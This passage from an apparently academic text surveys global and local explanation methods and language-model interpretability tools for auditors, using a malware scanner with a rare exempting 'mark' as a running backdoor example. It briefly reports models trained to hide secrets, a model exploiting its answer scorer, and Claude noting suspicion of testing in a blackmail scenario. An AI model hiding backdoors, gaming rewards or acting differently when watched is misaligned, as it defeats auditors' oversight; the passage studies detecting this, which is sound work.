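With white-box access to such a model, an auditor can extract the rules directly from it. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) treats every path through an ensemble's trees as a candidate rule, then selects a small set by criteria such as fidelity and coverage (the share of inputs to which a rule applies). One rule for a model of census data predicts an income above \$50,000 for people aged 28 to 60 who work no more than 89 hours a week and have capital gains above about \$7,000. The candidates would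 include a path that tests for a rare mark, but selecting by average fidelity or coverage would probably discard it.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature. The auditor shuffles the feature's values among the inputs, runs the model again and records how much its accuracy falls.

Suppose that a file is malicious exactly when it has both a macro and an obfuscated script. Shuffling the macro values makes the scanner misclassify another quarter of all files, so the macro's importance is about 0.25. Shuffling the marks only moves them between files. The scanner now catches the malicious files that lost a mark, but on average it misses as many that gained one. Accuracy stays the same, so the mark's importance is zero.

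An auditor can improve on this by comparing the scanner's new outputs with its old ones instead of with the correct answers. Shuffling the marks then changes the output for a file if it has a macro and a script and its mark appears or disappears:

$$\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.0005.$$

That is at least above zero, but it is still 500 times smaller than the macro's figure.

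Partial dependence gives a very different result. It sets a feature to a chosen value $v$ in every input, leaves the other features alone and averages the scores:

$$\text{PD}_i(v) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} f(x \text{ with } x_i = v).$$

The scanner's average score is 0.25 when the mark is absent from every file and 0 when it is present in every file. So partial dependence exposes the exception, even on a set of files that contains no marked file. The method averages over the other features but sets the feature of interest to each value in turn, so the rarity of the mark doesn't matter.

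Partial dependence has two weaknesses. First, opposite effects can cancel. If a lending model raises the scores of part-time workers under 40 and lowers those of older ones by the same amount, the partial dependence on part-time work can be flat. Second, exceptions that need a combination of features can also disappear. If the scanner's exception needs two odd strings, each found in one file in 1,000, adding one string to every file lowers the average score only from 0.25 to 0.24975, because hardly any file has the other string.

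The auditor could vary two features at a time, but the PDF detector that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt has 135 features, which make 9,045 pairs and about 400,000 groups of three. She also needs a list of features to vary, and a detector that reads raw bytes has no named features such as "mark".

### Averaged attributions

A popular shortcut is to compute an attribution for every input and average the results. The usual formula takes absolute values first, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel:

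$$I_i = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} |\phi_i(x)|.$$

For the scanner, take Shapley values with the reference input in which every feature is absent. Files with a macro and a script but no mark make up 24.975% of the total, and on these the macro gets 1/2 and the mark gets 0. Files with all three features make up 0.025%, and there the macro gets 1/6 and the mark gets −1/3. On all other files both get 0. So

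$$I_{\text{macro}} = 0.24975 \times \tfrac12 + 0.00025 \times \tfrac16 \approx 0.125,$$

$$I_{\text{mark}} = 0.00025 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.000083.$$

The mark's value is about 1,500 times smaller than the macro's, or about 500 times smaller if the reference is instead an average over random files. Either way, the mark's bar on a chart would be too short to see. Taking the absolute value also removes the minus sign, which indicated that the mark prevents flags.

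Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found in *Summarize with Caution* that all ten developers they interviewed used these averages somewhere in their work. Some already knew that the average fails to account for rare features with a large effect. The team tried three other summaries of the same attributions: the range from lowest to highest, the "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and how often a feature is among the top three for an input.

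The rankings differed a good deal depending on the measure. In a model that predicts income from census data, capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had very large losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean absolute value than capital gain but was in the top three for 34% of people.

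The range would help with the scanner, because the mark's attributions run from −1/3 to 0 and the macro's from 0 to 1/2, which would give bars of similar length. This works only if the data include at least one file with all three features. The typical range is designed to exclude extremes, so it would again give the mark zero.

### Merging many local explanations

Averaging attributions discards information about which features acted together. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes a "local-first" alternative, which extracts a rule for each of many decisions and then merges the rules into a global explanation.

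The GLocalX algorithm, which Setzu presents, builds a description of the whole model by merging local rules. It repeatedly takes the two most similar sets of rules and tries to merge them. Where rules agree on the outcome, it joins their conditions, so that rules for ages 15 to 20 and 25 to 40 become one rule for ages 15 to 40. Where they conflict, it removes the overlap from one of them. It keeps the merged set if this improves a score that rewards fidelity and penalises complexity. Finally, it discards the weaker rules.

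The join in that example also covers ages 20 to 25, which neither local rule mentioned. The method is guessing how the model behaves there, and guesses like this let it turn many narrow rules into a few broad ones. In Setzu's tests, GLocalX reached a fidelity of 85.1% with about 8.5 rules, while an unpruned decision tree reached 87.5% with more than 1,000. Simply pooling all the local rules produced a worse global explanation than either, with 2,660 rules and a fidelity of only 76.8%.

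The results for the final filter are more worrying for an audit. A loose filter left 31 rules on average, with a fidelity of 83.0%, while the strictest left 3.6, with a fidelity of 84.0%. Removing nearly nine-tenths of the rules didn't lower fidelity, so fidelity can't have depended much on what those rules covered. A rule about the scanner's mark would add at most 0.025 percentage points to fidelity, and a filter like this could easily remove it.

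Other merging methods also favour common patterns. *CFIRE* (2025) takes the important features from each local explanation, finds sets of features that frequently occur together, and builds rules from those sets. A set that appears in one explanation in 4,000 won't count as frequent. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes SP-LIME, which picks a few representative inputs and shows their LIME explanations. SP-LIME chooses inputs that cover the features with the most weight overall, so it is also unlikely to pick a marked file.

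All of these methods share the limits of the local method they start from. For example, LIME's usual sampling can't add a mark to an unmarked file, so merging its explanations of unmarked files will not produce a rule about the mark, however many are merged.

### Explaining one region at a time

An auditor can also explain a model's behaviour on a group of inputs, such as loan applicants over 60 or files from one customer, instead of on one input or all inputs. Some authors call these explanations "cohort" or "glocal". *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023), for example, uses groups of observations to explain a model that predicts how likely a shot is to score.

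The right region makes the scanner's exception obvious. On marked files alone, the fidelity of "macro AND script" is 75% instead of 99.975%. The mean absolute Shapley values there are

$$I_{\text{mark}} = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.083, \qquad I_{\text{macro}} = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac16 \approx 0.042,$$

so the mark is now the most important feature. Its value is 1,000 times larger than over all files, simply because unmarked files no longer dilute it.

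Measuring fidelity within a badly chosen region reveals almost nothing. For example, if the auditor splits the files by whether they have a macro, the surrogate's fidelity is 99.95% for one group and 100% for the other. Choosing regions is easier in fairness audits, because the law or the complaint often specifies which groups to compare. In a security audit, most of the auditor's effort goes into finding the right region.

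The explanations themselves can define the regions. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes SpRAy, which computes an attribution heatmap for each input and then clusters the heatmaps. An unusual cluster may come from a separate strategy that the model uses on some inputs. With an all-absent reference input, the scanner's marked files with a macro and a script would form such a cluster if the data included enough of them, because their attributions differ from those of flagged files.

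Another option is to collect the inputs on which a surrogate disagrees with the model. In a sample of 40,000 files, "macro AND script" would disagree with the scanner on about ten, all of which would carry the mark. This method uses the surrogate to find exceptions rather than to describe the model, and it needs only black-box access. It works so well here because the surrogate makes no other errors. With the film-review tree, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, a rare exception would be hard to find among thousands of ordinary mistakes.

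Smaller regions allow more accurate explanations but leave more inputs unexplained. Cesarini and colleagues measured this for anchors, which are rules that keep a model's decision the same with high probability. As the number of words the method could use rose from 10 to 10,000, the average anchor's coverage fell from 32% of reviews to 7%, while the share of correct predictions rose from 54% to 65%. A great many such rules would be needed to cover the whole input space.

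### Exact explanations and what they cost to compute

A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output, either for one input (local) or for every input (global), without using averages. The scanner's only global sufficient reason is all three features together. The mark belongs in the set, however rare it is, because without it the scanner could give either output for a file with a macro and a script.

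Bassan and colleagues prove that every model with yes-or-no features has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It consists of all the features that can change the output on their own for at least one input. By contrast, a single input can have exponentially many minimal local sufficient reasons. The global set is close to ideal for an audit because if race is not in it, race never affects the output directly.

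But the set doesn't show how each feature matters. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) instead defines a global sufficient reason as a formula that guarantees a given output for every input that satisfies it. "Macro AND script AND no mark" guarantees a flag, but "macro AND script" doesn't, because of the 0.025%.

Bassan and colleagues compared how hard these explanations are to compute for decision trees, linear models with a threshold, and neural networks. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows as a power of the number of features, and "hard" means no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. "Harder" problems would probably stay hard even with a machine that solved the "hard" ones instantly.

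| Task | Trees: local / global | Linear models: local / global | Neural networks: local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | easy / easy | easy / hard | hard / hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | hard / easy | easy / hard | harder / hard |
| Check that a feature is redundant | hard / easy | hard / hard | harder / hard |
| Check that a feature is necessary | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |

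Global explanation is harder than local explanation for linear models, at least when the task is to check or find a sufficient set of features. For one input, each feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so the auditor can fix the features that most strongly favour the decision until the rest can't overturn it. Globally, a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other weights brings the total to just short of the threshold. Checking whether one exists is the subset-sum problem, which is a classic example of a hard problem.

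This is consistent with the result by Yadav and colleagues that one counterfactual can answer the question for a linear classifier. They assume that features can take any value, so every feature with a non-zero weight affects the classification of some input. With yes-or-no features, a small weight may never change the classification.

For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier globally than locally. There is only one minimal global set, so the auditor can start with all the features, drop unneeded ones one at a time in any order, and always reach the same set. Locally, the order matters, and finding the smallest set can mean searching through exponentially many candidates. Each global check is also fast for a tree, because the auditor only has to compare pairs of leaves. A set is insufficient if two leaves with different outputs are compatible with the same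 values of its features.

For a neural network, each check is a hard problem, which auditors can give to software that proves properties of networks. The global task needs about one such check per feature. Necessity, by contrast, is easier to check locally. To check whether a feature is necessary at one input, the auditor flips it and runs the network once, whereas the global version requires the flip to change the output at every input. Bassan and colleagues also studied the task of counting how many settings of the free features leave the output unchanged, which is equally difficult locally and globally in all three kinds of model.

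By this measure, a linear model is as hard to explain globally as a neural network on the table's first three tasks. This challenges the common view that linear models are transparent, but it is a worst-case result. Subset-sum is easy in practice when the weights are small whole numbers, as on many credit scorecards. The results also concern only the difficulty of computing an explanation. Even one that is easy to compute may be useless to a person if it lists 80 features.

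Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, take up that last problem. Because a strict global sufficient reason includes every feature that ever matters, it may include nearly all of them. They therefore relax the definition to an average. A set $S$ qualifies if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P_z\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\big] \ge \delta,$$

which means that two random inputs with the same values for the features in $S$ get the same output with probability at least $\delta$. When the average runs over a fixed dataset, a simple procedure finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that is itself quick to run. The procedure drops features one at a time for as long as the probability stays above $\delta$. It works because adding a feature to $S$ can never lower the global average. It can lower the corresponding probability for a single input, and the local version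 remains hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

This is a striking result, but for the scanner it brings the original problem back. Take $S$ to be the macro and the script. Two files that match on both features can differ in output only if both have a macro and a script and exactly one has the mark, so the probability of agreement is

$$1 - \tfrac14 \times 2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.9995.$$

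With $\delta$ set to 99.9%, the macro and the script are enough, so the explanation omits the mark. Raising $\delta$ to 100% restores the mark only if the dataset contains a marked file with both a macro and a script. The strict definition includes the mark but can be intractable to compute. Averaging over a dataset makes the relaxed definition fast to compute but also hides the exception.

### How people use global and local explanations

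Researchers disagree about whether global explanations help people who already have local ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved understanding and kept users from trusting the model too much in some studies, but only added to the workload in others. The survey suggests that the difference depends on the task. Global explanations helped when users wanted to know how each variable affected a prediction from tabular data, such as the risk that someone will reoffend. They made no difference when users could check a prediction by reading the text it came from.

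People who want to understand a particular decision seem to get less from a global summary than from a local explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the EU's data protection law requires of explanations, some experts considered a global SHAP chart completely unhelpful for understanding the decision. Most found the local version somewhat helpful, though it left them with questions.

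Cesarini and colleagues also ran a user study in which 42 people recruited online classified film reviews with and without an explanation. Each explanation came from one of four methods: LIME (local), anchors (regional), or a surrogate tree or logistic regression (both global). The researchers measured usefulness by how quickly people answered, and anchors did best. Participants nevertheless preferred the global explanations, rating their satisfaction on a five-point scale at 3.04 for logistic regression and 2.96 for the tree, compared with 2.62 for anchors and 2.55 for LIME. When asked which explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 chose logistic regression and only one chose anchors.

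These results can't show that people prefer global explanations as such, because the methods differed in more than scope. The participants' comments suggest plausibility as another reason for their choices. Even some who chose the tree said that its words were really related to films or sounded like a review. A global list of common words such as "great" and "awful" will seem very plausible whether or not it is faithful.

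Okeson and colleagues studied more experienced users. They showed seven developers they had interviewed earlier a notebook with the standard ranking by mean absolute attribution, then a second notebook that added the other three rankings. Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings to look for insights or bugs. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic value that probably meant the data were missing or mistyped.

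The developers also became less sure they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues count this as a success because the developers had given simple, confident answers after the first notebook, even though it already contained plots of every attribution. That seems right, but the study didn't test whether their new answers were more accurate. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the effect might have come from looking at the same model a second time. Several developers doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their normal work.

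A newer idea is to have a language model explain the chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, four local and three global, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, ratings of "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26. The gains were about the same for local and global charts. A SHAP "beeswarm", a global chart that plots every input's attribution as a dot, had the lowest average rating for understanding, at 3.32. Unfortunately, it is the only one of the seven on which a rare, strong effect would show up as a few stray dots.

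Truss and colleagues recorded participants' ratings and the time they spent on each page but didn't test what participants had learned, so the study can't show whether the text made them better at predicting the model or finding its faults. The higher trust may not come from understanding the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to present each chart as a decision-support tool and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. Participants read in one of its texts that heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how the model works.

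## Reading parts of a language model's internals

The methods covered so far explain a model mostly in terms of its input features. For a large language model, this leaves out much of what people want to know. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an example in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin". An attribution over the prompt would probably give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas". Those scores would be correct, but they would miss the step from Dallas to Texas, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt and so can't be given a score.

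A surrogate such as a decision tree needs a fixed list of features, but a language model's prompt can be any text of any length, and its output is also text. An auditor can fit a surrogate to one narrow task, such as approving loan applications written in a fixed template, but the surrogate then describes the model's behavior only on that template.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that two models can give the same outputs even if one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Examining their internals might reveal the difference before the shortcut fails. Input attributions are still useful, however. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found gradient attributions more helpful for predicting a model's decisions than most tools that read its internals.

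A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and updates it over many layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for one token after one layer is an activation, $h$. Reading it requires white-box access.

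### Linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe checks activations for one property. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, such as true and false statements, records an activation for each at one layer, and fits

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is the probability that the property is present. The calculation is so cheap that a developer can run a probe on every token.

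A probe detects only properties that someone has labeled, and it can miss information that a weighted sum can't extract. It can also detect information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

Even a perfectly accurate probe may be detecting something other than the concept it was trained to find. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine noun. Suppose that in the texts a researcher uses to study the model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine translation could then represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which wouldn't. Probes have the same ambiguity, and only texts that include female doctors or men in other jobs can resolve it.

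The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the model's final output matrix $W_U$ to an activation from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. If "Texas" scored highly at a middle layer during the Dallas question, that would be a clue to the missing step. But the lens expresses every activation as a mixture of single tokens, so it works poorly for ideas that take a phrase to describe, such as "the user is probably a child".

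### Sparse autoencoders

An obvious alternative is to look at single neurons, but most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a direction spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary $d_1, \dots, d_M$ of unit-length directions:

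$$a = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most of the $a_i$ at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active directions, or "features", and a worse reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld point out that neither term rewards features that a person can understand. The features therefore have to be labelled afterwards, usually by a person or a language model that reads the texts on which each feature is most active. A grader can then check how well the label predicts where the feature will be active. A label for something that merely correlates with the feature can pass this check and fail when the texts change.

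For each token, an auditor gets a short list of labelled features with their strengths. The list omits whatever the reconstruction missed, and the dictionary depends on the texts used to train it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature found on chat transcripts didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature active on all of them. They also describe "absorption", where a specific feature takes over part of a general one and leaves, for example, a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who mistook this for a feature for all US cities would miss the two largest.

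### Tracing the circuit for one prompt

An SAE breaks down the activations at one site but doesn't show how the model gets from one site to the next. Ameisen and colleagues trace these steps with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The training objective again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

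Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder produces a surrogate that does not match the original very closely. For an 18-layer test model, the surrogate and the original had the same most likely next token on only half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy ones.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the surrogate by adding back the transcoder's error at each layer and freezing the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Its features now affect each other linearly, so the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

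$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. For the Dallas question, it includes a "Texas" feature on the way to "Austin". Graphs can have millions of connections, so software prunes them. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

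Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, which is sometimes exactly what needs explaining. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model picked out 1945.

The transcoder may also produce the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that matches the model's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties can make this more likely. On the Dallas question, such a replacement could connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and omit "Texas".

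### Relevance patching

Patching measures a component's effect by swapping in its value from another prompt. For example, an auditor can run the model on two loan applications that differ only in the postcode, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and record how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, which is slow for a large model. A common shortcut estimates every effect at once from the gradient:

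$$\text{effect}_i \approx (h'_i - h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the component's values in the two runs and $f$ is the output score.

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference $h'_i - h_i$ but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the layers. It needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. It gives one score per component, or per input field if the auditor applies it to the prompt, as Zhong and colleagues did. The scores are still linear estimates, so they can miss components that matter only in combination. The auditor also has to know what to vary between the paired prompts, as she does when choosing a reference input.

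### Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

Some newer tools produce ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with a question and one placeholder token for each activation $v_i$. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation to the placeholder's own vector $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

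$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The oracle then answers in words. Its training set has about a million examples, including questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to hide information. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

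The scaling step discards the length of each activation, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong signal from a weak one in the same direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the more serious concern that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could, without detecting anything about the model's processing. The question can also lead the oracle to guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%.

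Their main tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need a question. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. A verbalizer turns one activation $h$ into a description $z$ of a few short passages, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}(z)$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another model, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. A penalty then keeps the descriptions close to that style. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

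$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. For three Claude models it reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation at that layer was lost.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But they could check only claims about the input text. Auditors usually want claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody can look up whether those are true.

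Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective can't fix this, because a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. A test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports their argument. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

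Researchers disagree about whether more training leads to more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased along with usefulness. Chen proposes rewarding a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations compatible with it, rather than just one, and reports that this curbs the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduce false claims and let NLAs use several layers and positions. In their tests, long training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

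### From one prompt to every prompt

These tools cover different ranges of inputs and different parts of the model:

| Tool | Inputs covered by one result | Parts of the model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | All inputs similar to its training texts | One site, one property |
| Logit lens | One prompt | One layer and token at a time |
| SAE dictionary | All inputs similar to its training texts | One site |
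| Attribution graph | One prompt and one output token | MLPs in all layers, with attention frozen |
| Relevance patching | One prompt or pair of prompts | Any chosen components |
| Activation oracle | One prompt | The layers and tokens supplied |
| Natural-language autoencoder | One prompt | Usually one layer and token |

No tool covers both every input and the whole model. The transcoder comes closest, because its weights are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues multiply what feature $s$ writes by what feature $t$ reads to get a fixed "virtual weight" $V_{st}$. In principle, a table of all these weights would describe globally how features interact.

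In practice, most of the weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same vector space, so they overlap, and two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One of their remedies scales each weight by how often the two features are active together:

$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

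Many more of the strongest connections then make sense. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also deletes connections through which one feature switches another off.

The scanner's exception is a connection of this kind. Suppose a language model does the scanner's job, and its feature for the mark suppresses its feature for "flag this file". The flag feature is never active on a marked file, so $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]$ is 0, and so is the adjusted weight, however strong the suppression.

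Attention is the other obstacle, because much of the influence between features passes from one token to another along routes that change with every prompt. Virtual weights leave these routes out, and including them would require explaining why each attention pattern forms.

Restricting the inputs makes the task manageable. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 connects to a feature for answers that end in 5. This explains part of how the model handles one region of inputs, and it works partly because the researchers could list every input in that region.

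### Testing claims by intervention

The output of these tools rarely includes a causal claim. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that three of these tools didn't help an agent predict the effects of prompt edits. They also had a language model search NLA descriptions for statements that one thing caused another, and it found one for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

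The usual test of a causal claim is to change the component and see whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation removes the component, for example by setting it to zero. Patching replaces its value with one from another prompt. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

In the Dallas case, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, so a wrong explanation would probably fail the test.

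Other interventions have less predictable effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 should then give an answer ending in 2, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs by editing their descriptions. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description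 made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

They conclude that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but object that steering would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. This objection seems right, but an auditor who only wants to know whether the reward influences the answer may not need to decide whether the state is a belief.

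Lee and colleagues describe three common problems with interventions: changing one feature affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features can each appear to control the same behaviour. Success on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about others. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* found patterns in its graphs that predicted reasoning errors, and corrected some faulty reasoning by intervening on individual features, but the patterns differed greatly between kinds of task.

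The tests can also be lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers and keep the range with the largest effect. In a broader check, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they compared whole patterns of change, the corrected surrogate matched the original model fairly well one layer after an intervention, but much less well many layers later.

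### When a tool finds nothing

Interventions can confirm that a component matters, but auditors often want to show that something is absent, such as a backdoor or any use of race. Reconstruction error is then critical, because the part that a transcoder fails to reconstruct could contain the mechanism the auditor is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7% for their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million features, and 11.5% for their largest on the 18-layer model.

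Even a tiny error leaves room for a rare exception. Suppose the language model that does the scanner's job represents the macro, the script and the mark as three perpendicular directions of equal length. The macro and the script each vary with variance $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$, and the mark with $0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.001$. A dictionary without the mark would then explain

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{0.25 + 0.25 + 0.001} \approx 99.8\%$$

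of the variance. This is the same problem as a surrogate's high average fidelity, but inside the model.

Unusual inputs also tend to produce larger errors. In attribution graphs, the transcoder's errors appear as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no explanation. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that these nodes carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on rare or complex prompts. Attackers often use disguised inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues tested one, a request for a password-stealing office macro written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly every node on the disguised text was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

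Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so a feature for the mark wouldn't appear in the graph of an unmarked file. Ameisen and colleagues had to deal with this when they studied why the model sometimes makes up facts about people. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found that a "can't answer" feature is on by default and that a familiar name switches it off. An auditor can do the same only if she knows which prompts to compare.

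If an NLA's descriptions don't mention something, that is also only weak evidence that it is absent from the model. In a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model's responses stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA's descriptions indicated one. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. They add that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger.

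A null result is stronger evidence if the same tool has already found a similar mechanism that researchers planted. That test has to match the audit closely, including the layer examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this scoring system. The output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't, although it did mention some of the specific biases the model had learned.

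## Models that explain themselves

The methods described so far are attempts to explain a model after it has been trained. Before training, a developer can instead choose a model whose own structure serves as the explanation, so no information is lost in a separate reconstruction. But a person has to be able to follow that structure, and for most tasks only part of it can be simple enough.

### Models short enough to read

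An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Nothing else affects the score. The $d$ functions are therefore a complete global explanation, and their values at one input are a complete local one. The scanner's decisions fit this format exactly: flag a file if $m + s - 2r$ is above 1.5. They also fit a rule list, which is a chain of if-then rules that apply in order:

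1. If the file carries the mark, pass it.
2. Otherwise, if it has a macro and an obfuscated script, flag it.
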